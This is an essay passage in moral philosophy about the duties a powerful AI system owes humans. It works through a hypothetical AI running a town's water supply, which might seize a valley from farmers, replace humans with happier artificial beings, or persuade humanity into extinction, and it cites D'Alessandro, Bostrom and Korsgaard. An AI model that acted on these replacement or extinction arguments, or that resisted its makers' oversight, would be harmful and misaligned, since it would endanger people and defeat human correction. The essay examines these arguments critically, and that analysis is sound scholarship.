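For a consequentialist, the farmers' welfare counts even though they have nothing to offer. A powerful system can therefore owe more on this view than on Kant's or Scanlon's. If it could use its spare computers to find a cure for a disease that afflicts people in a distant country, it should do so unless it could do more good another way.

But everyone else's welfare counts too, including that of beings who don't exist yet. Suppose a farmer enjoys 5 units of welfare a year and needs ten plots to live on, while an artificial being could enjoy 8 units a year and live on one plot. The valley can support either 100 farmers or 1,000 artificial beings.

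| What counts | The farmers and their descendants stay | The system kills the farmers and replaces them | The farmers live out their lives without having children, and artificial beings take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare a year in the long run | 500 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Average welfare a year in the long run | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Welfare a year of the farmers now alive, over their normal lifespan | 500 | 0 | 500 |

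On the total view, which ranks outcomes by their total welfare, the system should replace the farmers. Even if killing them caused 20,000 units of suffering, the extra 7,500 units of welfare a year would outweigh it within three years.

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues for a milder version of this conclusion. Most people accept that we shouldn't badly harm future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, even if our choice also changes who will be born. Shiller thinks it is hard to accept this while denying that we should make a small sacrifice to benefit future generations greatly. Human lives are far from ideal, because we age, treat each other cruelly and want things we can't have. Shiller concludes that if artificial beings could have much better lives and make better use of the same resources, the decent thing would be to let them succeed us.

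Shiller rules out force and suicide, and has in mind something like the last column of the table. Shiller is addressing people, who would make the sacrifice themselves. The argument's main principle applies when we *ourselves* would lose comparatively little, so it does not permit an AI system to impose the loss on somebody else. The total view has no such restriction on who bears the loss.

Schwitzgebel describes three ways a more capable being might also matter more morally than a human. It might have much more of something that already matters, such as happiness or rationality, have some valuable capacity that we can't imagine, or divide and merge so that nobody could say how many people it was. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) reports the worry that such beings could legitimately claim scarce resources that would otherwise go to humans. AI systems needn't be individually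 superior to raise a similar worry. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, warn that if consciousness is central to moral standing, the combined interests of many AI systems might outweigh ours.

The threshold reply doesn't help much here. It makes each artificial being the farmer's equal, but a thousand equals still outnumber a hundred.

A better reply is that the artificial beings lose nothing if the system never creates them, whereas the farmers would lose their lives. That is why the bottom row of the table favours the farmers. But a view that counted only people now alive would also permit us to ruin the climate for everyone born two hundred years from now.

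Peter Singer holds that creating a new animal can make up for killing one that isn't self-aware, but that persons aren't replaceable in this way. He has defended this by treating each desire as a kind of debt, which its satisfaction merely cancels. On this view, a new person's satisfied desires can't make up for a dead person's frustrated ones. In *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, McMahan (2025) argues that this "debit view" is untenable. One awkward result is that creating anyone would be a loss, because every life leaves some desires unsatisfied.

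The replacements might also feel nothing. If the chance that they are conscious is below 6.25%, their expected welfare is less than the farmers' 500. This possibility gives the farmers little protection, and a superintelligence might be able to find out whether the replacements are conscious.

Or the system could leave people some room. If it already had 100,000 plots elsewhere, sparing the valley would reduce the welfare it could produce by less than 1%. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, quotes a passage in which Bostrom favours setting aside a small part of the universe for humans, even if this means slightly less value overall. Bostrom admits that someone who prefers this doesn't always put morality first.

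Most people who reject replacement probably do so because they think it wrong to kill someone to get a better total. That is a reason to give up the total view rather than a way to make it safe. Even when the total view favours the farmers, it gives them only a weak claim to the land, because the system would leave it to them only while that was the best use of it.

### A debt for being made

Parents sometimes tell ungrateful children that they owe them their lives. People might say the same to an AI system.

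Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, imagine an owner who takes this idea to an extreme. The owner has spent $1,000 building a robot with a humanlike mind and spends $10 a month maintaining it, but would now rather spend the money on a magazine subscription. When the robot objects to dying for a magazine, the owner calls it an ingrate. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare this to a couple who painlessly kill their nine-year-old son because they want to buy a boat. The couple argue that they wouldn't have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen. The boy does in a sense owe them his existence, but they can't demand that he repay it. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that creating such a being gives the *maker* special duties, like those of a parent to a child or a god to its creatures.

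It is harder to say what the child owes in return. The philosopher Jane English argued in 1979 that grown children don't owe their parents repayment for the sacrifices of raising them. She held that what they ought to do for their parents comes from the love or friendship between them, and may end if that does. Others think children owe gratitude, but even then, raising a child seems to count for much more than bringing it into existence. An aunt who raised her niece might reasonably expect the grown niece to visit her, but a father who left can't ask much of his daughter.

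If AI systems are similar, the town has a better claim to gratitude than the company that trained the model, because it looked after the system for years. But the town got its water in return, and people don't usually owe lasting gratitude for services they have paid for. The farmers did nothing for the system. It may have learned from human writing that included their letters to the local paper, but they didn't write those letters to benefit it, and gratitude is normally a response to goodwill.

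Most AI systems exist because somebody wanted to use them, but they might still owe a debt of gratitude if they were also treated well. A couple might have a child because their farm needs another worker, and then raise her with great affection. She would have reason to be grateful for that affection, even though they had her for her labor. If they only ever treated her as a farmhand, she would have much less reason to be grateful.

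Bad treatment can cancel a duty of gratitude. In Mary Shelley's novel, Frankenstein's creature offers to be docile "if thou wilt also perform thy part, the which thou owest me". That seems a fair condition for obedience, but not for refraining from murder. A man whose parents beat him may refuse to visit them, but he may not kill them for their house, and he certainly may not rob the neighbours. Similarly, a system whose makers abused it would have a complaint against them, and perhaps a right to defend itself, but its duties to the farmers would not change.

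Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, suggests that a highly sentient superintelligence would judge individuals separately from humanity as a whole. Van Belle has little confidence that it would favour its makers, because care for parents seems to have evolved in human societies where the old passed on what they knew. Van Belle says these are guesses without empirical support, but they are a reason not to count on a machine to care about its makers as children care about their parents.

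The comparison with parents may also be the wrong one. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* that what each side should do depends on the relationship. For example, a boss may give an employee orders, but not the other way round. The water system is something like a child to its developer, an employee to the council and a supplier to the townspeople.

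*Claude's Constitution* sets out the character that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wants them to have. In it, Askell and Carlsmith ask what Claude and Anthropic owe each other and say that they can't answer definitively yet. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of the models it has released for as long as it exists, except in extreme cases, and to interviewing each model before retiring it. It also apologizes for any unnecessary burdens it is imposing on Claude, if Claude is a moral patient. Fortune (2026) called Anthropic's stance on Claude's possible moral status unusual for a tech company.

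Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine human oversight for now, even where Claude might disagree on ethical grounds. Askell and Carlsmith admit to some discomfort about this. They hope Claude will work as a good employee would for a company they believe in, but concede that Claude differs from an employee in its rights, its pay and the kind of consent it has given. They also hope Claude will hold its values as its own, because imposed values can fail under pressure. That seems wiser than relying on gratitude, since a system that behaved well only out of gratitude might one day decide it owed its makers nothing more.

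### When a dutiful system is dangerous

An AI system could take its duties very seriously and still be a threat to humanity. D'Alessandro makes this case about deontology, the family of theories that judge acts by duties and not mainly by results. Deontology looks like a safe choice for an AI system because it forbids harming people. Many modern versions hold that harming is much worse than failing to benefit, so that we may not kill one person to save another, though perhaps we may to save a million. D'Alessandro shows where that can lead:

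1. Having a child creates someone who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Helping to cause pain is a way of harming, and helping to cause pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. Harming someone is permissible only if the benefits are dramatically greater than the harms.
4. The benefits of a typical life aren't dramatically greater than its harms.
5. So it is wrong to have children.

Suppose a child's life would contain pleasures worth 80 and pains worth 20. If harms weigh twice as much as benefits, the pains count for 40 and having the child is permissible. If harms weigh five times as much, the pains count for 100 and it isn't. The philosopher David Benatar also concludes that having children is wrong, but he starts from the bleaker premise that most lives are very bad. He accepts that it would be better if humans died out.

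An AI system that thought procreation was wrong might only refuse to help run fertility clinics. But it might expect people to use it to settle the galaxy and create at least 10²³ new beings. If it thought its duty was to minimize its own wrongs over time, it could decide to kill the roughly ten billion people who would make it do that. If it wouldn't do wrong even to avoid a greater wrong later, it could still try to persuade people to stop having children, and it might need to convince only a few leaders. Kant's theory isn't clearly safer. On Christine Korsgaard's reading, we may sometimes do what is normally forbidden if we would otherwise become a tool of evil, and a system that thought procreation was evil might think it was in that position.

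Contractualism has a similar problem, since nobody consents to being born. People would object to dying out, but an AI system certain of its principles might dismiss their objections as unreasonable. Other deontologists refuse to add up harms to different people, so for them a million deaths are no worse than one. Some would decide whom to save by flipping a coin weighted by the number of people in each group. If the choice were between human extinction and the death of half the population, the coin flip would result in extinction one time in three.

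Most people who found that an argument favoured human extinction would conclude that they had made a mistake. D'Alessandro agrees, but doubts that we can rely on an AI system to do the same. A rule against endangering people is hard to write. Almost every act carries some risk of serious harm, so a strict rule would forbid almost everything. A rule against acts above a certain level of risk gives no guidance when every option exceeds that level. Engineers could instead give harms and benefits more equal weight, but that would move the system towards consequentialism, and so back towards the conclusion that people should be replaced with something happier.

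The argument shows that this could happen but not how likely it is. The system would need great power, near-certainty about one moral theory and no common sense to restrain it. Still, D'Alessandro seems right that developers should put safety before moral perfection when the two conflict, because people can correct a safe system's ethics later but can't undo extinction.

### Living people and humankind

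An AI system could end humankind without harming anyone now alive. Suppose it gives everyone a long, comfortable life and persuades them, without deception, not to have children. Within about a century there are no humans left, yet the system has not wronged anyone in any obvious way. Now suppose another system kills nearly everyone but keeps ten thousand people on a pleasant island, where their descendants flourish for millions of years. That system has wronged billions of people, even though it preserved the species.

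Kantian and contractualist duties protect particular people, so they forbid the killing much more clearly than the persuasion. D'Alessandro reports that Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who examined extinction from Scanlon's point of view in 2017, found no obvious moral objection to voluntary extinction. People who will never exist can't reject a principle, so any duty to keep humankind going may be undirected, like the duty to leave the redwood standing. Consequentialists can object that extinction would reduce welfare, but that objection fails if happier artificial beings take our place.

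People alive today have a stake in what comes after them. Much of what they do, from planting forests to studying cancer, would seem less worthwhile if nobody were going to follow. They could therefore object on their own behalf to a plan that made them the last generation. But Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that artificial beings could provide a "collective afterlife", in which humanlike lives continue after our own deaths. If that is right, the objection is weaker when humanity leaves such successors.

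Bernard Williams defended the species more directly. He imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that their part of the universe would be better without us, and thought that we would be right to resist them out of something like loyalty to humanity. This loyalty may give people a good reason to fight, but it gives an AI system no reason to spare humans unless the system somehow counts itself as one of us.

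The living also have a claim to make up their own minds. D'Alessandro doubts that people would be choosing freely if a superhumanly persuasive system had campaigned for their extinction, and compares their decision to a suicide under social pressure. It would be hard to say exactly where honest argument ended and manipulation began. The water system promised to supply the town for as long as the town wanted it. It could talk the last generation out of having children and still keep that promise to the letter, because the promise wouldn't require it to supply water once nobody was left to want it.

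## Whether a duty binds a system that does not care about it

Suppose someone shows the AI running the town's water system that taking the next valley would wrong the farmers who live there. The AI checks the argument, agrees with every step, and takes the valley anyway, because it wants the land and doesn't care whether it wrongs anyone.

Whether the system ought to spare the farmers is a separate question from whether recognizing this would move it to spare them. The idea of having a *reason* makes the two easy to confuse. Some philosophers think that anyone who ought to do something has a reason to do it, whatever they want. Others think that an agent has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve something the agent cares about. If the second view is right, the indifferent system either has no duty to the farmers or has one that gives it no reason to act.

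### Williams on reasons and motives

Bernard Williams takes the second view in *Internal and external reasons*. He distinguishes two readings of the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the "internal" reading, the claim is true only if the act would serve some motive the person has, while on the "external" reading it can be true whatever the person's motives are. Williams thinks external claims are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else.

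He counts loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of judgment as motives, not just selfish desires. People can also be wrong about their reasons. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic, although he thinks he does. Someone may also stop wanting an outcome after imagining it more vividly.

So people could argue with the system about many things. If it dislikes leaving people thirsty and wrongly believes that the town has another supply, it has a reason to keep the water on without knowing it. But suppose it knows all the facts, and no amount of careful thought about what it cares about would lead it to spare the farmers. Then, on Williams's view, it has no reason to spare them.

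His main example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family insists that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams's argument goes roughly like this:

1. A reason must be something that could lead a person to act.
2. Owen has no motive to enlist, so his family's reason could lead him to enlist only if he came to believe in it and gained a motive by doing so.
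3. A rousing speech might have that effect, but someone who believes in external reasons needs more than this. Owen would have to gain the motive by reasoning correctly.
4. Correct reasoning starts from motives a person already has. If Owen could reach the new motive from those, he had an internal reason all along. If he couldn't, he has nothing to reason from.

Williams concludes that calling someone like Owen irrational is "bluff". We can still call an agent cruel or selfish, and the farmers could call the system both. He also sets aside whether "ought" works the same way as "has a reason", so his argument doesn't settle whether the system has a duty.

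Step 4 is the most open to question. Korsgaard objected in 1986 that it limits people's reasons only if we already know how far reasoning can take them. If reasoning could lead any agent to care about others, even this system would have an internal reason to spare the farmers. Williams allows that no sharp line separates rational thought from inspiration or conversion. Under his argument, then, anyone who says that the system has a reason must show how it could get there from the goals it has.

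### Foot on morality and etiquette

Philippa Foot separates duty from reasons more sharply in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train home, and then learn that he isn't going home, we take the advice back. Kant called such advice a hypothetical imperative, because it depends on what the person wants. He thought moral demands were categorical, meaning they hold whatever anyone wants. We don't take back "you shouldn't steal" when a thief tells us he likes stealing.

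Foot agrees that we say people should act morally whether or not they care about morality, but points out that we talk about etiquette in the same way. The rule that guests should answer a third-person invitation in the third person still applies to a guest who thinks it is nonsense. If a club bars women from its smoking room and the secretary reminds a member of this, he doesn't withdraw the reminder on hearing that the member will resign the next day. Yet few people think such rules give a reason to someone who doesn't care about them. So the way we use "should" can't show that morality gives everyone a reason to act.

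On Foot's view, a man who rejects morality is guilty of "villainy" but not of inconsistency. He would be irrational only if he defeated his own purposes, and wicked people often don't. Many people feel that morality binds them more strongly than this. Foot suspects that the feeling comes from strict teaching, and compares it to the sensation of falling while lying still.

On Foot's view, the farmers can say that the water system ought to leave them alone and does wrong by taking their land, even though it has no reason to care. But the comparison with etiquette makes that complaint seem rather weak. Suppose a group of AI systems had its own code of conduct, which allowed them to take land from anyone weaker. The water system would then be following that code while breaking ours, and the comparison gives no reason to prefer ours.

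According to Women in Parenthesis' *Philippa Foot Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives article for teachers* (2021), Foot later rejected the comparison and saw morality as a feature of the kinds of creatures we are. This view gives human morality a firmer basis than a rulebook would, but makes it less clear why the same morality should apply to a machine, which is a very different kind of thing.

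### Intelligence without concern

Williams and Foot were writing about people, nearly all of whom care about somebody. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) considers minds that might care about nobody. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. For example, a superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which an agent can use for any purpose. He allows for a few exceptions, such as a very simple mind that might be unable to hold a complicated goal, or a mind that wanted to be stupid and might not stay intelligent for long.

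The thesis fits Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but it doesn't depend on that view. Even if believing an act to be wrong always gave an agent some motive not to do it, a strong enough desire for paperclips could still outweigh that motive.

Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could be true even if there were objective moral facts that moved everyone who fully understood them, because a system could be brilliant at planning and yet lack the ability to understand those facts. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be an excellent planner.

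The thesis is therefore about what a system might do, not what it ought to do. Someone can accept the thesis and still believe, without contradiction, that taking the valley would be terribly wrong.

The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe, both in theory and as physical machines. But developers don't choose at random from all possible minds, and language models learn from human writing, so complete indifference to duty may be less likely than the thesis makes it sound.

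Even so, Lazar says in *Navigating the AGI Reckoning* that today's AI agents demonstrably depart from norms they understand, although language models analyse moral problems at least as well as human experts. This suggests that teaching the water system ethics wouldn't be enough to protect the farmers. It doesn't show that AI agents are indifferent to those norms, since people also do things they know are wrong.

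### Korsgaard's argument

Korsgaard tries to show that an agent can't consistently care about its own goals and nothing else. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, gives an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. People can step back from an impulse and ask whether it really gives them a reason to act.
2. To answer, they need some idea of who they are that makes certain things worth doing, such as being a parent, a doctor or a citizen.
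3. Such roles can change. They matter because a being that reflects on what to do can't act without some idea of this kind.
4. So anyone who treats anything as a reason is relying on the value of being a creature that acts on reasons. Korsgaard calls this their "humanity".
5. Reasons can't be purely private, so anyone who values humanity in themselves must value it in others.

A machine that reflected on its reasons would have humanity in this sense, even though it isn't a member of the human species. Korsgaard writes, "You must value your own humanity if you are to act at all." To support the fifth step, she imagines a man tormenting a stranger. The stranger asks how he would like it if someone did that to him. The man can carry on, but he can't hear the question as mere noise. Korsgaard thinks that once he understands it, he has to treat the stranger's objection as a reason to stop.

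Korsgaard's later essay *Valuing Our Humanity* says that when we treat what is good for us as worth pursuing, we express the value we necessarily place on ourselves. On this view, the water system is inconsistent as well as cruel, because it treats its own power to set goals as important enough to justify taking a valley but gives no importance to the same power in the farmers.

The argument is less convincing for a system whose goals have nothing to do with itself. A system devoted to making paperclips might value itself only as a means of making them. It would melt itself down if that produced one more paperclip. And even if it did value its own agency, it might not value anyone else's, just as a chess player wants to save her own king but not her opponent's.

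David Enoch raised a more general objection in 2006. Suppose Korsgaard is right that nothing counts as an agent unless it values rational agency. The water system could reply that it doesn't care whether it counts as an agent, and is content to be a "shmagent", which is as similar to an agent as possible but doesn't value rational agency. Someone who moves a rook diagonally isn't playing chess, but that doesn't give them a reason to play chess rather than some other game with the same pieces. Enoch thinks Korsgaard similarly still needs to give the system a reason to be an agent.

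Ferrero points out in *Constitutivism, Moral* that knowing what makes a knife good doesn't tell us what to do with one. We might have a decisive reason to destroy a perfect knife if someone was using it as a weapon. Theories like Korsgaard's have to show that the standards for agents bind us in a way that the standards for knives don't.

One reply to Enoch is that people can't stop being agents the way they can stop playing chess. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already acting as one by thinking about what to do. Another reply, from *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, is that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. For example, a father may have duties to his daughter even if he had no particular reason to become a father.

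These replies work better for people than for machines. People can't help asking what to do, but a machine might calculate which action would produce the most paperclips and never ask whether it had a reason to produce them. Korsgaard's argument would then not apply to it. But such a machine might not be a moral agent, in which case it would threaten the farmers much as a flood does, without wronging them.

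### Duties that hold whatever anyone wants

Moral realists believe that some facts about right and wrong don't depend on what anyone thinks. Many also hold that these facts bind everyone, whatever they want, so a system's indifference wouldn't cancel its duty. They can appeal to Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays. If he has a reason to avoid agony next Tuesday, then at least one reason doesn't depend on what a person cares about. Williams, by contrast, accepts that someone who had no interest in his health, even after thinking it over, would have no reason in the internal sense to take medicine he needed, which many people will find hard to believe.

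The main objection to realism is that it is unclear what moral facts are or how anyone could discover them. We can't observe wrongness the way we observe rain. If the farmers and a group of machines disagreed about the valley, there might be no test that both sides would accept.

Railton, a realist, thinks people expect too much here. In the Future of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), he compares moral knowledge to knowledge in general. Nobody can prove to a complete sceptic that we know anything, because any proof would assume some knowledge. But we have ways of testing beliefs that have given us science and technology. We also have ways of criticizing each other's conduct that have helped people solve real problems. His example is cooperative strategies that leave everyone better off, which we can justify without appealing to any one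 person's interests.

That example doesn't cover the valley, because sparing the farmers would leave the system slightly worse off. To condemn the system, Railton would need another feature of moral thinking he mentions, that it gives equal weight to everyone affected. The system could see that taking the valley fails this test and still not care. So even if realism is right about what the system ought to do, it needn't explain what would motivate the system to do it.

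Railton also denies that power can make an act right. Even the commands of an all-powerful and all-knowing God could be immoral, he says, unless God were also good. If so, taking the valley wouldn't be right just because the superintelligence that took it was too strong for anyone to stop.

### Would smarter systems be more moral?

The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that this dispute could have large practical consequences. On Hume's view, a system can have any values, however intelligent and rational it is. On Kant's view, some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational system would also be fully moral. If Kant is right, and more intelligent systems are also more rational, AI systems that designed ever more intelligent successors might produce ever more moral ones.

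Such systems might also reject their makers' values. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view but isn't certain. He adds that a system might be intelligent without being rational in Kant's sense, which may already include morality. Intelligence could also shape a system's values without improving them.

Three things would have to be true for this to protect people. Suppose someone gives Kant's view a 30% chance of being right. If it is right, they see a 50% chance that very intelligent systems will be rational in Kant's sense, and a 70% chance that the values such systems reach will favour people. The chance of all three is then about 10%.

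The last of these figures may be too generous. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) warns that superintelligent systems might all come to share values that have no place for us. For example, in trying to understand the universe, they might discover a cosmic purpose to which people are irrelevant. Even if they held the total view instead, the result would be bad, because that view favours replacing the farmers.

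The essay also argues that making systems friendly could backfire. To look after people reliably, a system would have to understand what it is like to have goals and to fail at them. That understanding would make it a rational agent, open to whatever values rational agents end up sharing. A cruder machine might never become one. This argument is very speculative, and people have much more obvious reasons to worry about the cruder machine.

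### Inventing an ethics

The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta thinks there are no facts to discover about the ethics of AI, and that we therefore have to invent a way of living with it.

The farmers can still have a complaint even though the system hasn't overlooked any fact, because people can apply standards they have invented to those who reject them. A woman who thinks it wrong to torture dogs will probably say that it would be wrong even in a country where everyone enjoyed it. She can say so while believing that people invented morality, because she is judging that country by her own standards. People could condemn the water system in the same way, even if it had never accepted their rules.

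They would have to give up the claim that the system is mistaken. If AI systems invented a way of living that had no place for farmers, no fact would show that ours was better. Realists think this is a serious loss, and it is if we want to say the farmers are right in some deeper sense. It makes less difference to what would happen in the valley, because a system that doesn't care about moral facts would take the land even if such facts existed.

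A more practical worry is that if people and AI systems have to invent rules for living together, the stronger side may get most of what it wants. For now, people write the rules and also train the systems that will have to live by them.

### When cooperation no longer pays

The cooperative argument avoids most of this dispute because it appeals only to goals that a system already has. A follower of Hobbes doesn't have to show that rational agency has value or that there are moral facts. These reasons are internal in Williams's sense, so even a system that cared nothing for people would have them while it needed people.

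Those reasons lapse once the generators and robots arrive, unless the system's goals include the good of the townspeople or keeping its word.

Foot thought that people could be moral without believing that morality was inescapable. A good person may simply want others to do well, or want to live openly and in good faith with their neighbours. Such a person has a reason to be honest even when honesty doesn't benefit them. Her example is the siege of Leningrad, where only the citizens' loyalty to their city stood between them and the Germans. They held out although nothing guaranteed that loyalty. She thought we might worry less about people abandoning morality if they saw themselves as "volunteers banded together" to fight for liberty and justice.

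A little concern of this kind could be enough to keep the town supplied with water. On the earlier figures, supplying it leaves the system 0.2 a year worse off. If the townspeople would lose 3 a year without it, the system has a reason to keep supplying them as long as it gives their good more than a fifteenth of the weight it gives its other goals. But if the system found a new use for the water that was worth 6 a year to it, it would have to give their good twice the weight of its other goals. The town would then be safer if the system also valued promise-keeping for its own sake. The system has promised the farmers nothing, so they would depend on its concern for them.

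Williams thinks it makes sense for a society to raise people to care about others, if only because those raising them do. People who train AI systems can have the same reason to teach them to care. They would have to do it early, because a system tends to protect the goals it already has. If it already cared about the townspeople, it would have reason to go on caring once it could manage without them, but otherwise it would have no such reason to start.
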